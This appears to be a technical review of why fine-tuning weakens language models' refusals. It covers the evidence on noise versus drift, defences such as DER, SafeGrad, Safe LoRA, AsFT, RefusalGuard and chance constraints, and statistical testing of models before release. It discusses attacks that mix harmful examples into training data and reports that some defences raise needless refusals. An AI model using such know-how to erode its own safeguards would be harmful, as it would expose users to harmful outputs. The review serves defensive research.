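Lowering the learning rate, using larger batches, and adding up gradients over several batches before each update all reduced the harmful-response rate. Capping the length of each gradient brought the rate down to 9.62%, and using LoRA brought it down to 3.72%. With the tuned settings, the model's score on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks fell from 80.5% to 74.8%, a drop not reflected in the usefulness score.

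Either noise or drift could explain these results. Dolly has about 14,400 examples, so one pass takes 900 updates with batches of 16 and only 56 with batches of 256. At a fixed learning rate, the damage from drift grows with the square of the number of updates, so the larger batches reduce it by a factor of about 256. They reduce the damage from noise by about the same factor, 16 because there are fewer updates and another 16 because each update is less noisy. These exact factors don't apply to Kim and colleagues' experiment, because they gave slower runs extra passes and used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each step. But the experiment still changed the amount of learning as well as the amount of noise.

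Other results fit neither explanation well. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the harmful-response rate stayed high however long training continued. At 0.00002, it fell from 15.56% to 8.56% over further passes, which would not happen if drift only accumulated. Guan and colleagues found that 100 outlier examples did the most damage with batches of 10 to 20, although smaller batches are noisier. They also found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 0.00005.

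The weight-averaging result is hard to interpret. After each update, the method computes

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t,$$

and the averaged weights $\bar\theta$ become the final model. Kim and colleagues say that this preserves knowledge from the original model. With $\eta = 0.25$, the best value in their comparison, the original model's share of the average is $0.25^{10}$ after ten updates, or about one millionth. The formula as written averages little more than the last update or two. It would remove some recent noise and almost no drift, so the large improvement would point to noise. If their code instead pulled the trained weights back towards the original model, it would reduce both.

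Comparing datasets gives clearer evidence. Kim and colleagues also trained on examples from Orca, a third instruction dataset. With 15,000 examples, about as many as in Dolly, the harmful-response rate was 0.0%, and with 50,000 it was 0.19%. A similar number of examples from Alpaca gave 18.46%. If noise alone wore refusals down regardless of the data, training on Orca should have produced a similar rate. However, part of the difference may come from the scoring, which counts phrases such as "As an AI" and "Hello!" as signs of refusal. A model could learn to use these phrases in harmful answers.

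Chance can still greatly affect a single model's safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up led to surprisingly different safety results. These differences make one run a poor predictor of the next, but they don't show that noise lowers safety on average.

### Measurements of drift during training

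Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights throughout harmless fine-tuning. They first trained a copy of the model on harmful answers and took the change in its weights as a "danger direction". A "safety direction" came from a copy trained to prefer safe answers. At each step $t$ of harmless training, they calculated how far the model had moved along each direction:

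$$p(t) = (\theta_t - \theta_0)\cdot\frac{V}{\|V\|},$$

where $V$ is the danger or safety direction.

Across three models and two datasets, movement along the danger directions increased steadily, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. When Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, it moved 6 units in a danger direction while its safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score fell below 1, as it would if the model had reached the edge of a basin.

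Evenly spread noise is very unlikely to produce this movement. In a space of 8 billion dimensions, a random path would have to be about 540,000 units from its start before its typical movement along any one direction reached 6. But some of the shared movement may reflect the training method rather than danger, because the danger directions and the harmless fine-tuning both come from supervised training on example answers, while the safety direction comes from a different method. Projecting the same path onto a direction from another harmless dataset would show how much of the movement is due to the method.

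The drift also slowed as the amount of training grew. Training on 50,000 Alpaca examples instead of 3,000 took about 17 times as many updates, but final movement along one danger direction rose only from about 8 to 12. A constant drift would have increased that movement about 17-fold, and a random walk about fourfold. The $T^2$ and $t^4$ formulas can therefore describe at most the early part of such a run.

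A second experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to testing the cause. They scored every Dolly example by how much further a single update on it would move the weights towards danger than towards safety. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each of five sets of 1,000 examples, from the highest scores to the lowest. The harmful-response rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. Every run had the same batch size and number of examples, so the amount of training cannot explain the difference. The sets may also differ in how noisy their gradients are, but the steady decline is what systematic drift would produce.

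To build a defence, Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, measured drift in the model's internal activations instead of its weights. They identified a small group of directions that are active when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses a request. As they fine-tuned the model, harmful requests activated these directions less and less, the directions rotated, and the attack success rate rose. However, they trained repeatedly on the same ten harmful examples, which would probably push the model steadily in one direction, so this measurement provides little evidence about harmless fine-tuning.

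### An experiment to separate the two causes

To separate noise from drift, a researcher could fine-tune copies of one model on the same data, with the same step size and number of updates, and change only the batch size. Each batch would be a random draw from the whole dataset, so every copy would have the same average gradient at the start. Larger batches would then reduce noise without shortening the drift. If the cost to refusals with batches of 16 is 1, the simple model predicts:

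| Batch size | All drift | Half drift, half noise | All noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 256 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The experiment should use plain gradient descent rather than AdamW. AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, including their noise, so a larger batch, by reducing that noise, would lengthen the systematic part of each step even at the same learning rate. The experiment should measure the fall in the log-probability of refusals, because the harmful-response rate can stay flat and then jump at the edge of the basin. Running several random seeds per batch size would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

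Averaging weights across runs would provide a second check. If eight copies of the same model train on different random batches, averaging their final weights should cut the damage that noise does to refusals to about an eighth and leave the damage from drift almost unchanged.

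## Fine-tuning methods that hold refusal behaviour in place

Researchers have proposed ways to protect refusals during fine-tuning by acting on the training data, the gradient, the weights or the model's internal activations. Most of their experiments simulate an attacker who mixes harmful examples into the training data. Fewer use only harmless data, which is closer to what a company would normally train on.

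### Replaying safety examples

The simplest defence, SafeInstr, mixes a few harmful prompts with safe answers into the fine-tuning data. Alssum and colleagues compared it with methods from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They treated safety training as the old task and fine-tuning as the new one.

Their best overall method was Dark Experience Replay (DER). It stores harmful prompts $x$ together with the aligned model's logits $z$, which are the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. Fine-tuning then minimises

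$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\big[\|f_\theta(x) - z\|^2\big],$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ stands for the current model's logits. A stored refusal shows only which token came next, while the logits record how the aligned model ranked every alternative, so each stored example constrains the new model more tightly.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no examples. Before fine-tuning, it estimates from the Fisher matrix how much each weight matters for safety, and it then penalises changes to the important ones. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) also needs no safety examples during fine-tuning. It keeps the model's final hidden states on the new data close to those of the aligned model. A-GEM stores examples but uses them only to correct the gradient. These are the results for Llama-2-7B after training on harmless data:

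| Method | Harmful responses after mathematics | Mathematics score | Harmful responses after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

When 10% of the mathematics data was harmful, the harmful-response rate was 76.7% with plain fine-tuning, 16.6% with A-GEM, 5.8% with SafeInstr, 2.7% with LwF and 2.3% with DER. When the harmful share rose to 20%, LwF's rate rose to 55.6%. DER needed few stored examples, as reducing them from 250 to 50 raised its rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

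DER also made the model overcautious. After the mathematics training with 10% harmful data, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that look dangerous, compared with 1.3% for plain fine-tuning and 3.0% for LwF. A company that limits both needless refusals and harmful answers would have to include harmless borderline prompts among the stored examples, or measure needless refusals separately.

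### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute two gradients at every update, $g_u$ for the loss on the user's task and $g_s$ for a safety loss on stored examples. If $g_u\cdot g_s$ is negative, a step that reduces the task loss raises the safety loss. SafeGrad then removes the conflicting component:

$$g_u' = g_u - \frac{g_u\cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s.$$

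For example, with $g_u = (3,1)$ and $g_s = (-1,1)$, the dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is $(2,2)$, which is at right angles to $g_s$. The model then takes a step against $g_u' + w\,g_s$, where $w$ sets how strongly it trains on safety. A-GEM uses the same projection but leaves out the $w\,g_s$ term.

SafeGrad's safety loss is the KL divergence between the reference model's and the current model's output probabilities on the stored prompts. With ten stored examples, this loss gave a harmful-response rate of 4.6%, compared with 31.5% for training on the text of the refusals. In a larger test, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on film reviews mixed with harmful examples, which made up a quarter of the data. The harmful-response rate was 53.8% for plain fine-tuning, 37.5% for SafeInstr and 4.2% for SafeGrad, with almost the same accuracy for all three. But SafeGrad draws a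 separate batch of safety examples for every update, so these examples have much more influence than in SafeInstr. The comparison of the two losses used the projection with both, so it doesn't show how much the projection contributes.

Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.02 between the two gradients on harmless data, which means almost no conflict. The cosine fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and to −0.16 when all of it was. A-GEM corrects a gradient only when there is a conflict, yet it reduced the harmful-response rate from 66.0% to 0.9% after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics. Many individual updates in that experiment must therefore have involved conflicts, even if these would be hard to detect in an average. The two papers also used different models.

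The projection removes less of the conflict when the safety gradient is noisy. Let $c$ be the cosine between the true safety gradient and its estimate from a small batch, and suppose the rest of the estimate is random. Projecting out the estimated direction then removes, on average, only a fraction $c^2$ of the true conflict, so three quarters of it remains when $c = 0.5$. A larger safety batch raises $c$, and the added term $w\,g_s$ can offset some of the conflict that remains.

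### Fixed directions in the weights

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also traces the loss of refusals to movement along a few sensitive directions. A developer who knew those directions in advance could restrict movement along them without storing any safety examples.

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, estimate a safe subspace from two public versions of a model. For each layer, they subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get a matrix $V$. After ordinary LoRA training, they project the layer's update $\Delta W$ onto the subspace that $V$ defines. They replace the original update with the projected one only in layers where the two differ too much. They needed to project about 11% of layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) uses Safe LoRA in its analysis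 because the method is simple and takes little compute.

The formula does something different from what its name suggests. The exact projection is $V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$. If $V$ is square and has full rank, this is the identity matrix, and projecting changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues also offer a faster version,

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F},$$

where $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This is not a true projection, because it rescales each direction by how much alignment changed the weights there. The average scaling factor is $\|V\|_F/n$ for a matrix with $n$ rows. With a norm of 4 and 4,096 rows, that is about 0.001, so a projected layer would lose nearly all of its update unless the update happened to lie in the strongest alignment directions.

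*AsFT* applies its restriction during training, by adding a penalty on the part of the update outside the alignment direction:

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\|(I - C_{\text{aligned}})\,\Delta W\|^2.$$

The idea for the penalty comes from measurements of how far a model's weights can move before safety fails. Llama-2's weights could move 13 times as far in the alignment direction as in a harmful direction, and the ratio was 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. When 10% of the mathematics data was harmful, the penalty reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-response rate from 56.0% to 14.4% and slightly improved its performance in mathematics.

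Later tests of Safe LoRA and AsFT were less favourable. Alssum and colleagues tested Safe LoRA with 10% harmful data and measured harmful-response rates of 24.4% to 72.4%, depending on the task. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) trained Qwen-3.5-4B on mathematics with half the data harmful. Both methods kept the harmful-response rate close to the reference model's, but accuracy was only 13.5% with Safe LoRA and 13.8% with AsFT, compared with 63.3% for plain fine-tuning.

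A likely reason is that the restrictions block useful learning along with harmful learning. If alignment is a single direction among millions, almost every update lies outside it, and AsFT's penalty is close to a penalty on the total size of the update. Ponkshe and colleagues found that mathematics updates and harmful updates overlapped with the alignment directions to about the same extent, which also supports this explanation.

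### Directions in the activations

RefusalGuard, Asif and Amiri's method, freezes the weights and trains small edits to the model's hidden states, while protecting the aligned model's refusal directions. At selected layers, it replaces a hidden state $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh),$$

where $R$, $W$ and $b$ are trainable and $R$ has only a few rows. The objective is the task loss plus $\lambda\,\|P(\tilde h - h)\|^2$, averaged over edited positions, where $P$ projects onto the refusal directions.

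RefusalGuard computes this penalty on the task data, not on harmful prompts. It can still protect refusals of harmful prompts because every edit is a combination of the rows of $R$. If training makes those rows orthogonal to the refusal directions, no edit can move a hidden state along those directions, whatever the prompt. This holds only at the edited layer, because later layers process the edited state and could still turn the change into a weaker refusal.

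Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three kinds of harmless data and measured attack success rates on three benchmarks:

| Training data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34–39% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 33–38% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

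These comparisons change both the penalty and the training method, because LoRA trains weights while RefusalGuard edits activations. In a separate test that varied only the penalty, it accounted for most of the protection. Editing activations without the penalty ended with an attack success rate of 41%. With the penalty, the rate was 12% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 7% at $\lambda = 0.5$, and the latter is the same rate as before training. The score on useful tasks fell from 0.781 without the penalty to 0.772 and 0.749 at those two settings.

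### How an average hides failures

DER and SafeGrad both train on an average loss over their safety examples. Entesari and Fazlyab point out that such an average can look acceptable while some refusals collapse. For safety prompt $x_i$ with desired response $y_i$, they define the degradation as

$$\Delta_i(\theta) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The degradation is positive if fine-tuning has made the safe response less likely. A degradation of 0.1 means the response is about 10% less likely than under the reference model, and 1.8 means it is about six times less likely.

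Suppose a company tests two models on 100 safety prompts and requires an average degradation of at most 0.1:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Change on each prompt | All 100 worsen by 0.09 | 90 improve by 0.1, 10 worsen by 1.8 |
| Average degradation | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Prompts that worsen by more than 0.1 | 0% | 10% |

Both models pass, but in Model B, small improvements on prompts that were already safe offset severe losses on ten others. Counting improvements as zero would help, but an average degradation of 0.1 would still allow almost 10% of prompts to worsen by more than 1 each.

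This test is finer than a cap on the harmful-response rate, which also allows some prompts to fail every time. It compares the model's responses to each prompt with the reference model's, so a prompt that the reference model already answered harmfully counts as a failure only if the responses get worse.

### A limit on the share of degraded prompts

Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the fraction of prompts that worsen by more than a threshold $\tau$:

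$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\{\Delta_i(\theta) > \tau\} \le \alpha.$$

This is a chance constraint, a limit on how often something may go wrong. The indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 for a degraded prompt and 0 for any other. Because it is flat everywhere except for a jump at $\tau$, it has no useful gradient. They replace it with a function that is never smaller, in their experiments the ramp $\max(1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau),\,0)$, and require

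$$g(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(1+\beta(\Delta_i(\theta)-\tau),\,0\big) - \alpha \le 0.$$

Any model that meets this condition also meets the original limit on the same prompts.

Their main settings are $\tau = 0.1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. The ramp then simplifies to $10\,[\Delta_i]_+$, where $[\Delta_i]_+$ is the degradation with improvements set to zero, and the condition becomes

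$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n [\Delta_i(\theta)]_+ \le 0.005.$$

So the method does limit an average, but a far stricter one in which improvements on some prompts cannot offset losses on others. Model B exceeds this limit by a factor of 36. Model A exceeds it by a factor of 18, even though none of its prompts worsened by more than 0.1. With such a strict limit, the model probably learns much less.

These settings also undo part of the intended focus on the worst prompts. The ramp has the same slope for every positive degradation, so a prompt that worsened by 0.001 gets the same weight in the correction as one that worsened by 3. The paper describes an exponential version, $e^{\beta(\Delta_i-\tau)}$, which gives badly degraded prompts much more weight, but the experiments don't use it.

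To stay within the limit during training, the method applies the same filter as the safe gradient flow. With $L$ as the fine-tuning loss, it chooses the direction $d$ closest to $-\nabla L$ that satisfies

$$\nabla g\cdot d \le -\kappa g.$$

Entesari and Fazlyab set $\kappa$ to the inverse of the learning rate. As in CPO, a single step may then use the entire measured margin, including any error in it. The step must also correct any measured violation in full.

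### What a batch of ten can measure

Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that their guarantee requires exact values of $g$ and its gradient, and that noise from small batches can cause violations. As a remedy, they suggest a buffer $\rho > 0$, which changes the filter's condition to

$$\nabla g\cdot d \le -\kappa\,(g+\rho).$$

The experiments estimate the constraint from ten safety examples per update. The share of degraded prompts in a batch of ten changes in steps of 10%, which is too coarse to check a 5% limit. If 5% of all prompts are badly degraded and the rest are unchanged, 60% of batches contain no degraded prompts, so the filter doesn't correct those updates. Even if 10% are degraded, 35% of batches contain none. A batch that does contain one can trigger a very large correction, because a single prompt that worsened by 0.06 breaks the limit for the whole batch.

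Ten examples per update are much better at detecting a small loss spread across all prompts than a severe failure on a few. The noise therefore matters most in the second case, which is the one the method was designed for. Repetition helps somewhat, since training lasts about 2,000 updates and each of the 5,000 safety examples appears about four times on average.

A buffer would not fix this at the same batch size. For a true rate of 5%, the standard error from ten examples is 6.9 percentage points. This exceeds the entire limit, so a buffer of that size would require a negative share of degraded prompts. With about 300 examples, two standard errors would be 2.5 points, and a buffer could cover them while leaving half the limit available. The paper lists no value of $\rho$ for its experiments, so the reported results probably come from the filter without a buffer.

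The optimiser may also break the guarantee. The proof assumes a step of exactly $d$ times the learning rate, but the training settings list AdamW for every method. If AdamW processes the filtered direction, its rescaling and momentum may produce an update that no longer satisfies the filter's condition.

### Results with half the data harmful

For each model, Entesari and Fazlyab started from a public chat model and trained it on 5,000 examples labelled safe. The result served as the reference model. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful, and tested it on 700 harmful prompts. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B and school mathematics:

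| Model or method | Harmful-response rate | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 43.0% | 28.0% |
| Reference model | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Safe LoRA | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Chance constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The chance constraint kept the model's harmful-response rate almost at the reference level and preserved more accuracy than Safe LoRA or AsFT. But its accuracy was less than half that of plain fine-tuning, and the model ended slightly worse at mathematics than the original chat model. On two easier tasks, sorting film reviews and news articles, the harmful-response rate was 34.0% and accuracy stayed above 92%.

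When less of the training data is harmful, SafeGrad offers some developers a better compromise. With 5% of the mathematics examples harmful, SafeGrad had a harmful-response rate of 41.5% and an accuracy of 62.3%, while the chance constraint had a harmful-response rate of 38.6% and an accuracy of 39.5%. Entesari and Fazlyab report no runs on purely harmless data.

On the other two models, keeping to the reference is a weak standard because the initial safety training made them worse:

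| Model | Original | Reference | Plain fine-tuning on mathematics | Chance constraint on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% |

The filter worked as designed on Llama, but the model still gave harmful responses to almost four in five harmful prompts, because a constraint on degradation cannot make up for a poor reference model.

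The filter also failed to preserve the safety of better reference models. Antibody, a defence that changes the initial safety training, produced reference models with harmful-response rates of 20.4%, 22.4% and 42.6%. After mathematics training with the filter, these rates rose by 12 to 14 points. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the likelihood of the stored safe responses doesn't fully capture the extra safety, and that these references may have needed a stricter threshold. In either case, the measured constraint did not reliably track the actual harmful-response rate.

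The permitted share $\alpha$ also had little visible effect. On film reviews, raising it from 1% to 20% left the harmful-response rate between 30.0% and 32.0%, with no clear trend. Replacing the filter with a Lagrangian multiplier made little difference on film reviews (31.1% with the multiplier, 31.7% with the filter). On mathematics the filter did better, with a rate of 30.3% against 38.0% for the multiplier. The filter roughly doubles the time per update.

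### Whether curvature defeats these methods

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that first-order defences, which block movement in sensitive directions, protect only temporarily because curvature bends the training path back towards those directions. The paper calls for methods that track the sensitive directions as they change and limit how fast training bends towards them.

The objection is strongest against directions fixed before training. Suppose training increases $x$, and refusals stay intact only while $s = y + 0.05x^2$ remains at zero. At the starting point $(0,0)$, only changes in $y$ affect $s$, so a fixed projection keeps $y$ at zero, and $s$ rises to 0.8 by the time $x$ reaches 4. A method that recomputes the sensitive direction after every step of 0.1 would lower $y$ as $x$ grows and finish with $s$ at about 0.02. This error comes from curvature within each step, and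 a filter that also measures $s$ can correct it later.

Recomputing the constraint therefore answers part of the objection, and some experiments are consistent with this. In the comparison by Alssum and colleagues, EWC used sensitivities measured once, before training, and ended at 44.8% after training on harmless mathematics. A-GEM recomputed its safety gradient throughout about 3,000 updates and ended at 0.9%. In Entesari and Fazlyab's test on mathematics, SaLoRA, which removes a precomputed safety direction from each gradient, did no better than plain fine-tuning (65.6% against 63.7%), while SafeGrad lowered the figure to 49.5%. These methods also differ in other ways. For example, SafeGrad trains directly on safety examples.

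Recomputing the direction at every update keeps it current but introduces sampling error from a batch that may contain only ten examples. A fixed direction can become outdated, though a developer can estimate it once from a large set of examples. Recomputation also doesn't prevent error from curvature within a step. A larger safety batch reduces the sampling error, and shorter steps reduce the error from curvature.

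### Repeated rounds of training

None of the experiments with DER, SafeGrad, Safe LoRA, AsFT, RefusalGuard or the chance constraint trains a model on several rounds of new data. Alssum and colleagues train on safety and then on one task, and the others also fine-tune only once. Their results therefore cover one night of the chat assistant's training rather than a year of nightly updates.

The choice of reference model matters over many rounds. Suppose the company applies the chance constraint to the assistant every night, using the previous night's model as the reference. The constraint permits an average degradation of 0.005 each night, which could add up to 1.8 over 365 nights and make safe responses about six times less likely, even if every nightly check passed. If the company keeps the original reference all year, the total limit stays at 0.005.

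If the original reference stays fixed, methods that copy its outputs would also resist later improvements. DER, for example, penalises any difference from the stored logits, so it would discourage a model from refusing fewer harmless requests that resemble the stored prompts. The chance constraint penalises only a fall in the likelihood of the safe response. A company that improves its refusals could add new examples and raise the standard for the old ones, but it should not lower that standard automatically after each update.

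A developer could test both choices by running each method on Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's three-task sequences, once with the original reference and once with a reference that changes after every task.

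## Testing each updated model before it is released

A company can also let models exceed the limit during training, as long as users never interact with those models. It tests each candidate model and releases only those that pass. The company then needs one reliable measurement per release instead of one per update.

### The Seldonian scheme

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a general scheme on this idea. They call it "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm $a$ turns random data $D$ into a model $a(D)$ and must satisfy

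$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

For a cost limit $d$, $g(\theta) = J_C(\theta) - d$, which is positive when the model is over the limit. The algorithm trains a candidate on one part of the data and uses the rest to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost. If that bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the company keeps its current model.

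Thomas and colleagues tested the scheme on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, where the policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. A standard algorithm often chose policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure releases an unsafe model, but it doesn't limit the share of unsafe models among the releases. Suppose 80 of 100 candidates are slightly over the safety limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, while the other 20 are safe and pass half the time. The company then releases about four unsafe models and ten safe ones, so about 29% of its releases are unsafe. If fine-tuning steadily weakens refusals, most candidates may be over the limit, as in this example.

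### HC-RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a Seldonian test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, also trains the candidate against a stricter limit, so that it is more likely to pass:

$$\bar C + K(\delta)\,S \le \tau, \qquad K(\delta) = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

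Here $\bar C$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost scores, $\tau$ is the limit, $B$ is the training batch size, $n$ is the number of held-out prompts, and $t$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. With $\delta = 0.1$, $B = 100$ and $n = 4{,}000$, $K$ is about 0.56, and nearly all of it comes from the small training batch.

The candidate then answers the held-out prompts. It passes if $\bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,S/\sqrt n$, calculated from those answers, is at most $\tau$.

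HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model in 30 runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta = 0.1$. But every candidate passed the test, so the runs did not show whether the test would stop an unsafe one. Also, 30 runs without a failure are barely enough to support a failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence.

Chittepu and colleagues then compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits, using a 3-billion-parameter model and one run per limit. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It judged the response more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%.

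Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the harmful-or-harmless labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, so a score below zero doesn't show that a response is harmless. Their guarantee covers only the average learned score. To cap the rate of harmful responses, a company has to run the test on labels that record whether each response is harmful. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that users' prompts after release resemble the test prompts.

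### Why the test data must be separate

A model chosen because its measured cost looked low usually has a higher true cost than the measurement suggests. Let $\hat c_i$ be an unbiased estimate of candidate $i$'s true cost $c_i$, and let the company choose the candidate $i^*$ with the lowest estimate. That estimate is no higher than any other candidate's, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat c_{i^*}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\min_i \hat c_i\big] \;\le\; \min_i c_i \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[c_{i^*}].$$

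Suppose ten versions of the assistant all have a true harmful-response rate of 2%, and the company samples 400 responses from each. Each sample will contain eight harmful responses on average, but the lowest of the ten counts will be only about four, a measured rate of 1%. A fresh sample of 400 from that same version would again contain eight on average.

Training involves many more such choices, because every update favours parameters that did well on the training data. Chittepu and colleagues chose their stricter training limit partly to offset this effect. The guarantee itself depends on the held-out data, which was not used to choose the candidate.

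### How many clean samples a rare harm requires

If a model's true harmful-response rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no harmful response in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

A ceiling of 1% therefore takes about 300 clean samples, and a ceiling of 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the test allows a few harmful responses, it needs more samples:

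| Harmful responses allowed | Samples for a 1% ceiling | Samples for a 0.1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

These numbers are much smaller than those from Hoeffding's inequality, which is too cautious for rare harms.

The smallest test for a 2% cap on harmful responses requires 149 clean responses in a row, and it rejects many good models. A model with a true rate of 1% passes only 22% of the time. If the test uses about 1,160 samples and allows up to 15 harmful responses, the same model passes about 87% of the time, and a model at 2% still passes less than 5% of the time.

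The t-test in HC-RLHF is unsuitable for harmful-or-not labels. If no sampled response is harmful, the mean and standard deviation are both zero, so the upper bound is also zero, even with only ten samples. With 100 samples, a model exactly at the 2% cap has a 13% chance of producing no harmful responses and passing, when the test is supposed to allow at most 5%. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if its guarantee relies on an approximation like this t-test.

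The samples must also be independent. If the model always answers some prompts and always refuses the others, 3,000 responses, 30 to each of 100 prompts, contain no more information than one response to each prompt.

### Weekly releases and reused prompts

A 95% test gives much less assurance over a year when a company repeats it every week. If every candidate is just over the limit and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one of 52 candidates passes is $1-0.95^{52}$, or 93%. Requiring about 690 clean samples per test instead of 300 restores 95% confidence for the whole year, by the union bound. With new prompts each week, the tests would need about 36,000 prompts a year.

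Reusing one set of test prompts saves money but can make the result meaningless. Suppose a model answers 6 of 300 prompts harmfully. The company adds those six to its safety training, and the next model refuses them. The new model gives no harmful answers on the 300 prompts, which appears to support a 1% ceiling on its harmful-answer rate, but its rate on other prompts may still be 2%.

Reusing the same prompts also means that a failure they don't cover is missed in every test. If a model fails only on a type of request that makes up 1% of harmful traffic, about 5% of random 300-prompt sets will contain no such request. A company that reuses one of those sets all year will miss the problem all year. With new prompts each week, the chance of missing it twice in a row is about one in 400.

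Feng, Pennello and colleagues studied this problem for medical software in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022). They simulated a developer who tried 50 changes to a model on the same 100 test cases. Every change made the model worse, and the developer kept building on those that passed. In 75% of runs, at least one worse model passed a test with a nominal 10% error rate. By the end, the test indicated that the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, had risen by at least 0.02, but the AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

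A company can limit the damage by telling its developers only whether each model passed. The next model can then depend on the test prompts only through the earlier passes and failures, which leaves at most $2^T-1$ possible models over $T$ releases. For 52 releases, applying the union bound to all these models requires about 3,900 clean samples, far fewer than 36,000. But a model with a true harmful-response rate of 0.1% would pass only 2% of the time, so a practical test would have to be larger and allow some harmful responses. The calculation fails if developers see which prompts the model failed.

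Feng and colleagues found corrections for repeated testing that approve more good updates than the standard one. In a simulation with 15 tests of mostly good updates, the standard correction approved two on average, while methods that reuse the error allowance from each approved update approved 4.5 to 5.5. The best of these methods also accounted for how similar the models were.

### How much safety scores vary

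The sample sizes above assume that the test always measures the same thing. Fraser and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning small models five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and giving each one 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% of requests with one seed and 82% with another. If all five models were equally safe, sampling error would produce a gap of at most about 5 points, on average, between the highest and lowest rates. A company has to test the exact model it will release, because another model trained the same way may be less safe.

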